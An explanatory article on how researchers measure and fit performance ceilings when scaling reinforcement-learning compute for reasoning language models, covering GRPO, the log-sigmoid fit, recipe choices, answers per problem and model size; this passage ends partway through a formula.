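# Performance ceilings in reinforcement-learning compute scaling for reasoning models

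## What reinforcement learning for reasoning is and what a performance ceiling can mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it gives an answer. To turn a base model into a reasoning model, developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks each final answer, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, because a computer can grade them by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests.

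More of this training generally improves scores, but each further increase in computing power often brings a smaller gain, and researchers then speak of a ceiling. They use the word for several different quantities, so a model can be at one ceiling while far below another.

### The training loop

In the notation of Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a model with parameters $\theta$ receives a problem $x$ and writes a complete answer $y$, reasoning included. Such a sampled answer is a rollout. A verifier, the checking program, returns a reward $r$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not. Training aims to make the expected reward as large as possible:

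$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r]\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool of problems and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model that produces the answers. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a lucky correct guess gets the same reward of 1 as a sound derivation.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the clearest public example. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without the usual intermediate stage in which a model imitates worked examples (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Each training step used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions, and a rollout could run to 32,768 tokens (65,536 late in training). Programs compared mathematical answers with known results and ran code against test cases. The model received one reward for correct answers and another, equally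 weighted, for using the required format. Each step updated the model's parameters, and about every 16 steps the system drew new rollouts from the updated model. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The adjustment needs some standard for judging a rollout. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), relies on a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. Zhihong Shao and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero. GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question. If the rewards in the group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rollout with reward $r_i$ has the group-relative advantage

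$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If 12 pass, a correct attempt gets +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. A correct attempt therefore counts for more on a problem the model usually fails. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per problem than other methods because it scores each attempt by comparing it with the others on the same problem.

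When all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that such problems contribute nothing to the update, and their procedure filters them out. So if the model fails every attempt at a problem, it learns nothing from that problem on that visit, however much it might have to learn.

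The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO limits the size of this change by clipping. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a set band around 1, further change in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. DeepSeek-AI added a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself, and updated that copy every 400 steps. Khatri and colleagues leave out the KL penalty. Such choices, together with batch size, numerical precision and the order of the problems, make up a recipe.

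### Pass rate and compute

The pass rate is the average share of sampled answers that the verifier accepts. A long run visits each training problem several times, so a pass rate on those problems would reflect memory as well as skill. Researchers therefore hold some problems out of training. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 random problems from a mathematics dataset of roughly 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps they sampled 16 answers to each held-out problem, so each point on their curves is based on 16,000 graded answers. These validation problems come from the same source as the training problems, while those in a benchmark such as AIME do not, and results on the two can differ. In some small-batch runs, Khatri and colleagues saw benchmark scores stall while the validation pass rate was still climbing.

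Researchers measure the amount of training in three units. The first is the training step, which is one update of the parameters. Steps are easy to count but hard to compare across runs, because a step covered 32 questions for R1-Zero and 2,048 in the largest mathematics run by Khatri and colleagues. Steps also take more compute as a run goes on if the answers get longer, as R1-Zero's did.

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues also used 100,000 GPU-hours on a single run, but with newer chips and a model of 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Most of the GPU-hours in such runs go to generating answers, called rollouts. In the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, 64 of 80 GPUs generate answers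 and 16 update the model. GPU-hours also include the time chips spend waiting for work, so better scheduling can make a recipe look more efficient without changing what the model learns from each answer.

The third unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), is a single arithmetic step, and it allows comparisons between different machines and stages of training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because they ask how to divide one budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Converting GPU-hours to operations requires an assumption about how busy the chips were. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an example in its essay *How far can reasoning models scale*. Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of one of its models, on H100 chips capable of about $10^{15}$ operations a second.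 At 30% utilisation, that comes to about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Epoch AI acknowledges that utilisation in this kind of training could well differ from 30%, so the result is perhaps accurate to within a factor of two.

### Why the amount of compute became a question

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1's performance "consistently improves with more reinforcement learning" and charted its AIME accuracy rising with training compute on a logarithmic axis. The company did not give absolute amounts of compute. The finished model averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model. Its successor, o3, came out a few months later and used ten times as much compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for reasoning training alone.

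DeepSeek's publication reported 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. An earlier estimate by Ege Erdil, which Epoch AI repeats, was $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations for DeepSeek-R1, about 20% of pretraining. DeepSeek's GPU-hours support the lower figure. If an H800 matches an H100 in speed and runs at the same 30% utilisation, R1-Zero used about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is 3.6% of the $3 \times 10^{24}$ that Epoch AI gives for the base model.

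Because reasoning training took up such a small part of the budget, developers could scale it up much faster than training as a whole. Epoch AI estimated that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow to the overall rate of around four times a year. The gains from this extra compute depend on the shape of the curve relating performance to compute. Epoch AI thought the early charts looked log-linear, with a fixed gain for every tenfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off, and if they are right, the last tenfold increase would improve performance much less than the first.

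### Five meanings of "ceiling"

A metric's bound is the highest possible score, which for a pass rate is 100%. A curve that flattens just below this bound may only mean that the test has too few hard questions. In 2024, OpenAI said that recent models scored too well on two standard mathematics benchmarks for the results to distinguish between them. Some scales have no such bound. An Elo rating, which predicts the odds of one player beating another, can keep rising as long as stronger players appear.

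The asymptote of a recipe, written $A$, is the pass rate that a fitted curve approaches as training compute grows without limit while the recipe, base model and training problems stay the same. Khatri and colleagues estimate $A$ at about 64.5% for their longest run. This is an extrapolation from a finite run, and it depends on the recipe, model and data together, so a different loss function or a larger base model can change it.

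Coverage at a sampling budget is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, for a stated $k$. Researchers measure it with pass@k. If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $R(x)$ on each try, then, in the formula of Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*,

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - (1 - R(x))^k\right]$$

At $k = 1$, coverage (pass@$k$) is the pass rate. At large $k$, it gives nearly full credit for a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries. Coverage means little without its $k$, because even random tokens would hit on a correct answer given an astronomically large number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues concede. They use the base model's pass@256 as a practical upper bound on what reinforcement learning could achieve in a single attempt, which is how a measure of breadth came to be used as a ceiling.

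The verifier limit is the pass rate a model would get from the verifier in use if it answered every problem correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns separate rates to false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and false negatives, where it rejects a correct one. Only false negatives affect the limit, so if the verifier rejects 5% of correct answers, the limit is 95%.

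The score of a reward-optimal policy is the highest expected reward any model could achieve on the given problems with the given verifier. The definition does not involve training, so a training run can plateau far below this score. If the verifier makes no mistakes and rewards only correctness, the score is 100%, which is also the upper bound of the metric. False positives can raise it above the verifier limit. For example, if an answer key contains a misprint, a reward-optimal model gives the misprinted answer and receives a reward that a perfect mathematician would miss.

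A hypothetical example shows how much the asymptote and coverage can differ. Suppose there are 100 held-out problems and a perfect verifier. The base model solves 40 of the problems 50% of the time, another 40 2% of the time, and the last 20 never. Its pass rate is about 21%, but its pass@256 is about 80%, because 256 tries are nearly always enough to solve a problem with a 2% success rate. Reinforcement learning then runs until the curve is flat. The trained model always solves the 40 easier problems and 20 of the middle group, but it can no longer solve the other 20 in the middle group. This could happen if groups of 16 rollouts on similar training problems contained a correct answer only about 28% of the time, while the rest of the training pushed the model away from the methods those problems need.

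The pass rate has nearly tripled, to 60%, and a fitted curve would level off there. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, has dropped from 80% to 60%. It would be correct to report both that this recipe tops out at 60% and that the untrained model could already solve 80% of the problems. Of the 40 points still missing, the base model could reach 20 by repeated sampling before training, but not the other 20.

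## Fitting a saturating curve to reinforcement-learning compute

An asymptote is a prediction about training that nobody will ever carry out, so its value depends on which curve researchers choose and how they fit it. Several later studies have adopted the method from a paper that Khatri and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

A reinforcement-learning recipe contains many separate choices, and some that look good in a short run do badly in a long one. Testing every choice at full length would have taken too much compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours even though they stopped their comparisons of single choices at 16,000 GPU-hours or earlier. They wanted to run a recipe for a while, fit a curve to the results and predict the rest of the run. In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter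 article about their paper, Nathan Lambert contrasts this with the scaling laws of pretraining. Developers use those laws to choose the size and data of one very large run that they cannot rehearse. Reinforcement-learning curves help them decide which algorithm to run for much longer on a model they already have.

### The formula

The curve gives the pass rate $R$ on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours of training:

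$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the asymptote, which must lie between 0 and 1. Their difference, $A - R_0$, is the total improvement the recipe can deliver. The rest of the expression is the fraction of this improvement that the run has achieved so far.

The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is an amount of compute. When $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, the denominator is 2 and the run has made half its total gain. A recipe with a smaller midpoint gets going sooner. The exponent $B$ is a pure number that sets the steepness of the climb, and its meaning is easier to see after some rearranging:

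$$\frac{R - R_0}{A - R} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still to come. Each doubling of compute multiplies this ratio by $2^B$, so it doubles if $B$ is 1 and quadruples if $B$ is 2. On logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line with slope $B$. Khatri and colleagues plot it this way to compare the efficiency of recipes with about the same asymptote.

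The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so the formula is called the log-sigmoid law. The S is symmetric because the same $B$ sets how quickly the curve rises from $R_0$ and how quickly it approaches $A$. The steepness of the climb therefore affects how the fitted curve approaches the ceiling.

### A worked example

For the 100,000 GPU-hour run on the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model, the published curve parameters are $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ GPU-hours. The table below uses these values in the formula. The starting pass rate of 0.30 is illustrative and affects only the last column.

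| Compute (GPU-hours) | Multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of total gain | Pass rate if $R_0 = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,455 | 0.5 | 24% | 38.1% |
| 10,909 | 1 | 50% | 47.3% |
| 21,818 | 2 | 76% | 56.4% |
| 54,545 | 5 | 94% | 62.4% |
| 109,090 | 10 | 98% | 63.8% |

Increasing compute from one midpoint to two takes about 10,900 more GPU-hours and adds 9 percentage points, while going from five to ten takes about 54,500 more and adds 1.4. With the exponent $B$ at 1.70, each doubling of compute multiplies the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by about 3.2, so reaching 90% of the gain takes roughly 13 times as much compute as reaching 10%. At $B = 1.09$, a value that Khatri and colleagues found for coding problems, it takes about 56 times as much.

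### From a training run to a fitted curve

Before any reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model to imitate written-out reasoning, using about 32 billion tokens in total. The rise in performance therefore starts from a model that already writes out its reasoning step by step.

The fit uses only the validation pass rates that Khatri and colleagues recorded every 100 steps. The 100,000 GPU-hour run lasted 7,400 steps, so it provides only about 75 points, or roughly 37 for a fit that stops halfway. Each point is fairly precise, with a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points from sampling 16,000 answers.

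Khatri and colleagues then discard the start of the run, because the pass rate follows the S-curve only after the first pass through the training problems. During that first pass, which took about 1,000 steps and 1,500 GPU-hours in most of their runs, the pass rate rises fast and almost in a straight line. In less stable recipes, the early points can also stall or jump about. The team chose the 1,500 GPU-hour cut-off by trial, since later cut-offs left too few points and earlier ones added noise.

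Fitting $A$, $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ all at once proved difficult, so they search a grid:

1. Take 71 candidate values of $A$, from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and 100 evenly spaced values of $C_{\text{mid}}$, from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours.
2. For each of the 7,100 pairs, find the $B$ that brings the curve closest to the measured pass rates, using a standard curve-fitting routine.
3. Keep the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

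The step size explains why the published asymptotes are all multiples of 0.005. Different starting guesses for $B$ led to identical results.

To see how much the choice of data matters, Khatri and colleagues refitted the longest run over several ranges. Points from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave $A = 0.645$ and $B = 1.70$. Starting from zero gave the same values, and starting from 5,000 left $A$ unchanged and lowered $B$ to 1.67. Fitting the whole run, from zero to 100,000, raised $A$ to 0.655 and lowered $B$ to 1.56. The asymptotes $A$ are all close, though the full-run fit suggests that the second half of the run flattened slightly more slowly than the earlier fits predicted.

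The formula can only rise, so it cannot describe a run that collapses. Khatri and colleagues' baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were hitting the length limit before they finished, so they claim predictability only for stable recipes. The same problem arises in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which fits the sigmoid to compute measured in floating-point operations, using a method that discounts outliers. Where a run was too erratic to fit, the paper uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of its ceilings are extrapolated and others are measured.

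### How the forecasts fared

A curve with three free parameters can easily fit past points, so the useful test is whether it matches points left out of the fit. Khatri and colleagues tested this by fitting the early part of a run, extrapolating the curve and then letting training continue. All the runs in the next table use their recipe, ScaleRL, which combines existing techniques. Scout is Meta's Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The last two columns are calculated from the published parameters.

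| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to | $C_{\text{mid}}$ | $B$ | $A$ | Share of gain at end of fit | Share at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |
| 8B, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |

In all three cases the later measurements landed close to the extrapolated curve. This is a success, because many recipes in the study did not remain stable for that long. The method also worked on a second model with a different architecture.

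The forecast was an easier test than the 100,000 GPU-hour total suggests. According to the fitted parameters, the 8B run had made 93% of its gain before the forecast began, and the remaining 50,000 GPU-hours were expected to add about another 5%. If the run started from a pass rate of 0.30, that is an increase of about 1.6 percentage points. The result confirms that the curve kept flattening as the formula predicted, but it gives much less information about whether someone could have forecast the plateau from the steep part of the climb, when most of the gain was still to come. The Scout run was somewhat harder to forecast because compute nearly tripled and about 8% of the gain remained.

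Khatri and colleagues also trained one model on mathematics and code together and fitted a separate curve to each subject. The mathematics curve had $A = 0.595$ and $B = 2.05$, while the code curve had $A = 0.615$ and $B = 1.09$. The extended runs again stayed in line with the forecasts. The two asymptotes are similar, but the code curve approaches its asymptote much more slowly because its exponent is lower. At ten times its midpoint compute, the code curve has covered about 92% of its gain, against 99% for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and say that other mixtures of training data need study.

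The same reinforcement-learning recipe can give different results on different runs, so Khatri and colleagues trained three independent copies of the standard 8B run. The fitted $A$ varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat two recipes as having the same ceiling if their asymptotes differ by less than 0.02. They could not find a single margin for $B$ because its uncertainty depends on $A$. They compare efficiency only between recipes with similar asymptotes, after refitting both with the average $A$.

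Three runs are a small sample for estimating a spread, and all three used the same model and batch size. If the 0.015 is a distance from the middle value, two runs of the same recipe could differ by 0.03, which is more than the margin. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between recipes are therefore weak evidence that the recipes themselves differ. The gap between the 8B model's 0.645 and Scout's 0.710 is well above the noise.

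### The formula in other settings

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues used the formula to forecast scores on outside benchmarks, which is harder than forecasting a validation pass rate. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B, fitted the curve to the first 200 steps, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts held up well for mathematics benchmarks and for the average over all benchmarks, but were much less reliable for coding and planning tasks. Scores on individual benchmarks also fluctuated more than the average did. The scores of the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the formula predicts, while those of the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to a log-linear law, which has no ceiling.

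*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same equation to a different measure of success. Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Here $R$ is the share of 3,323 target theorems that the model has proved at least once during training, and $C$ is the number of attempted proofs. This share can never fall, because a theorem stays in the count even if the model later loses the ability to prove it. Its asymptote is therefore closer to a limit on coverage than to a limit on the pass rate.

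Bailey and colleagues checked their fits by deleting the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data and by dropping half the points at random. The fitted asymptote varied by 1.1%, and they treat smaller differences with caution. They note that nobody can observe a true asymptote, and they use the fitted one to supplement long runs. In their study of chess models, Shen and colleagues did not fit $A$ because their runs ended before any plateau.

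### One pool of problems

Pretraining runs with larger compute budgets usually train on more text, but the larger runs in Khatri and colleagues' experiments make more passes over the same 52,000 or so problems. At the standard batch of 48 problems per step, a 16,000 GPU-hour run goes through the set about ten times. The number of passes in the longest run is less certain, because Khatri and colleagues give its batch size as 2,048 prompts in one place, but their other batch sizes count answers, with 16 answers to a problem. If 2,048 counts answers, each step covered 128 problems and the run made about 18 passes. If it counts prompts, the run made about 290.

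ScaleRL permanently removes a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, so later passes cover fewer problems and the harder ones recur more often.

The figure of 0.645 therefore assumes endless repetition of one set of mathematics problems. The formula has no term for the number of distinct problems or their difficulty. A harder set would presumably give a lower $A$ for the same model, and a supply of fresh problems might give a higher one.

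*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives some evidence on whether repeating training samples limits performance. In its experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, performance when data were scarce depended mainly on the total volume of training and much less on the number of unique samples. If the same is true of the mathematics set used by Khatri and colleagues, a larger pool of similar problems would not raise $A$ by much. But the finding is for a given volume of training, and it may not hold for the asymptote $A$, which assumes unlimited repetition.

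Bailey and colleagues report contrary evidence from a method in which a second copy of the model keeps writing new, easier theorems related to those still unproved. The fitted asymptote was 7% higher than with their best ordinary reinforcement learning on the fixed set, well outside their 1.1% margin. New problems appear to help most when they are chosen to lead towards problems the model cannot yet solve, because repeating an unsolved problem produces no correct attempts to learn from.

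In Interconnects, Lambert also questions the study's data. In his group's experience, 8B models can learn to solve most problems of this type by imitating worked solutions, so a curve fitted to such problems may not carry over to the harder material that stronger models need. He asks for the study to be repeated on different kinds of data. Khatri and colleagues changed the data only by adding coding problems, which moved the mathematics asymptote from 0.610 to 0.595, a shift within the variation between repeat runs.

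## What raises the fitted ceiling and what only speeds the climb

Khatri and colleagues kept the problems almost constant but varied most other choices in the recipe, and recorded which changes moved the asymptote $A$ and which moved only the exponent $B$ or the midpoint. Raising $A$ makes it possible to reach scores that the old recipe would not reach with any amount of compute, while a change that only speeds the climb reduces the compute needed.

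The ScaleRL paper reports two sets of experiments, which gave different results on what moves the ceiling. It first added single changes to a weak baseline and ran each version for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combined the winning changes into ScaleRL and removed one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

### Adding single changes to a weak baseline

The baseline was a form of GRPO without the KL penalty. Because answer generation and model updates ran in parallel, each answer came from a version of the model that was a few steps out of date. The loss corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, which GRPO clips.

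The loss functions in the comparison differ in how they treat this ratio. DAPO, which the baseline used, clips it token by token as GRPO does, but lets a probability rise further than it can fall before clipping. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer. CISPO multiplies each token's update by its ratio up to a cap, so a token whose probability has changed a lot still contributes. GSPO and CISPO both reached much higher asymptotes than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead late in training.

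Part of that gap may come from tuning. DAPO's asymptote rose as Khatri and colleagues loosened its upper clip, then fell when they loosened it too far. CISPO gave about the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was also insensitive to its setting once they had found the right order of magnitude, but some of its runs diverged partway through. On the 8B model they could restart from an earlier checkpoint, but on Scout the instability kept coming back.

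Of the changes with reported figures, numerical precision had the largest effect. The chips that generate answers and the chips that train the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this error directly affects the ratio. The mismatch is worst at the output layer, where the model converts its internal state into token probabilities. Using 32-bit numbers in only that layer raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and problems.

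Filtering out problems whose answers all passed or all failed also raised the asymptote, as did dropping problems the model had already mastered. Averaging the loss over problems, so that each problem counts equally, gave the highest $A$ of three averaging methods. Three ways of normalising the advantages made almost no difference.

Khatri and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how scheduling affects the ceiling. In the method they adopted, the chips that generate answers switch to each new version of the model as soon as it is ready, even in the middle of an answer. In their main discussion, they say this speeds the climb to a similar asymptote, but in an appendix they list it among the few choices that change the asymptote itself.

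### Taking the changes out again

In their second set of experiments, Khatri and colleagues report seven variants of ScaleRL, each with one ingredient changed to an alternative setting. One went back to DAPO, another to lower precision at the output layer, and others to the older scheduling, the older loss averaging or the full batch. All seven had asymptotes within the 0.02 margin of each other and of ScaleRL. Higher precision had raised the baseline's asymptote by 0.09, but removing it from ScaleRL had no measurable effect.

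The variants differed mainly in efficiency. When fitted with a common asymptote, CISPO had an exponent of 2.01 and DAPO had 1.77. At these exponents, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain would take about 9 times as much compute with CISPO and about 12 times with DAPO.

One explanation is that the ingredients can substitute for each other. CISPO may tolerate rounding errors that would derail DAPO, in which case either CISPO or the precision fix would be enough. Removing one ingredient at a time cannot reveal this, because the other is still there. Khatri and colleagues keep the apparently redundant parts for a similar reason, and one test supports that choice, because Scout, the larger model, did worse when they removed the precision fix from its recipe.

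The short runs are also weaker evidence about asymptotes. At 4,000 GPU-hours, ScaleRL's published curve has covered about 70% of its total gain, so a fit that stops there has to extrapolate the rest. None of the seven variants puts the mastered problems back into the pool, so only the short runs support the claim that dropping them raises the ceiling.

### A limit on learning or the start of a breakdown

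In a weak recipe, a low asymptote may reflect training that is about to fail, even though the model could still have learned more. The baseline broke down at about 3,500 GPU-hours. A looser clip in DAPO postponed the breakdown to about 5,000, the precision fix to about 6,000, and CISPO to about 7,000. The same changes also raised the fitted $A$.

The breakdown often comes with a rise in the share of answers that hit the length limit. In runs with 768 answers per step, performance typically got worse once 10–15% of answers were cut off, and it did not recover without intervention. If the pass rate flattens shortly before the breakdown, the curve-fitting procedure treats this as an approaching ceiling. That would explain why the asymptotes converged in the second set of experiments, where every variant stayed stable for 16,000 GPU-hours.

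Instability does not explain the differences between the stable runs. The table compares four runs of the 8B model. The pass rates are calculated from the published parameters, using a starting rate of 0.30 for illustration.

| Run | $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Pass rate at 16,000 GPU-hours | Pass rate at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard (768 answers per step, 14,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
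| 8B, 512 answers per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| 8B, batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| 8B, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 52.8% | 62.6% |

Larger batches and longer answers raise the ceiling but slow the climb. On these figures, the long-answer run overtakes the standard run at about 35,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run does so at about 38,000. A developer who compared the recipes at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the standard one, which has the lower ceiling.

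The larger-batch run reached a higher asymptote even though about 7% of its answers were cut off at times, compared with less than 5% for most of the standard run, so fewer cut-offs cannot explain the gain. Greater variety in the model's output does not explain it either, because entropy, a measure of that variety, fell at almost the same rate per step in both runs. The gain from allowing longer answers plausibly arises because some problems need more working than 14,000 tokens allow.

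The 0.035 gap between these runs and the standard run is only slightly larger than the 0.03 by which two repeats of the same recipe could differ, and each setting was run only once. Both runs also did better on outside benchmarks, which strengthens the case for a higher ceiling. The gap between the standard 8B run and Scout is much larger, at 0.10, and Scout passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But the two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size.

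### Dividing a budget of answers

Khatri and colleagues also tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers per problem while holding the batch at 768 answers. $A$ stayed between 0.585 and 0.610, and they concluded that the choice was of secondary importance.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, searched a much wider range, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. They measure compute by the total number of answers:

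$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems in each step, $n$ the number of answers per problem and $M$ the number of steps. They varied $n$ from 8 to 2,048 and trained on two sets of mathematics problems, grouped by how often an untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the model solved 30–60% of the time, and the hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most one time in sixteen.

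Each value of $n$, the number of answers per problem, produced its own S-shaped curve. Runs with larger $n$ improved more slowly but kept improving for longer, so the best $n$ grew with the budget, up to a limit. On the easy set the limit was 512, and raising $n$ to 2,048 gave no further improvement. On the hard set the limit was lower, and $n = 512$ led to a lower final score.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts. A group of 16 attempts includes at least one success about 15% of the time, and a group of 128 does about 72% of the time. The larger group gives the model something to learn from far more often, but the same compute allows only an eighth as many steps. On problems the model never solves, the extra attempts teach it nothing, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues think this is why smaller groups did better on the hard set. Smaller groups allow more updates on the problems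 the model sometimes solves.

More answers per problem also reduced interference, where an update that helps with one problem sets the model back on another. Even on the easy set, some training problems ended with pass rates near zero. For the same total compute, progress was more even with 128 answers per problem than with 8.

These results are compatible with those of Khatri and colleagues, who found that a large enough batch raises the ceiling. The main comparison in the *IsoCompute Playbook* holds the number of problems at 32 per step, so increasing $n$ also increases the batch. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues fixed the batch at 8,192 answers, the best $n$ on the easy set still increased with the number of steps, but there was no regular pattern on the hard set.

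Changing $n$ moved the score by 9.2% on the easy set and 3.1% on the hard set, compared with 1.9% and 2.2% for changing the number of problems per step. The scores come from 300 validation problems with four answers each, which gives a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points. The effect of $n$ on the easy set is well outside that noise, but the hard-set effects are close to it. The compute frontier also takes the best result from many runs at each budget, which favours lucky runs.

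The size of the problem pool also limited the benefit. With the training set cut to 500 problems, the best $n$ was only 256, and at 512 the model overfitted and its validation score fell. Combining a KL penalty with a bonus for varied output gave the best results on the easy problem set but made training unstable on the hard one.

### Model size

Zelin Tan and colleagues, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept one recipe and changed the model. They trained all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 50,000 mathematics problems, three times each. Their measure is the test loss $L$, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. For a model with $N$ parameters and compute $C$, they fitted

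$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The term $E(N)$ sets the starting level and $k(N)$ the rate of improvement. The rate increases with model size but cannot exceed $K_{\max}$. It reaches half of $K_{\max}$ when the model has $N_0$ parameters. For the base models, one fit gives $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in compute reduces the share of wrong answers, calculated from these values. The last column gives the measured average after training.

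| Parameters | $k(N)$ | Reduction in wrong answers per tenfold compute | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 5.8% |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 6% | 14.2% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 28.5% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 39.5% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 50.6% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 56.4% |

Under this fit, no model of any size could do better than about 27% per tenfold increase, so a model with 72 billion parameters already gets most of the benefit of size. Early on, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model at equal compute, because each of its steps used less compute and it could take more of them.

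When fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters, the law predicted $k = 0.122$ for the 72B model, close to the 0.114 in the table. It also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but with a $K_{\max}$ of only 0.07 to 0.09, so a model's gain from extra compute depends on more than its size. The gains carried over to other mathematics tests but barely to code or science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

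This formula describes only the climb. With unlimited compute it predicts no wrong answers at all, for a model of any size. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues try a version with a floor, where $D$ is the number of training samples:

$$L = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha} + \frac{\lambda(N)}{1 + (D/D_0)^{\beta}}$$

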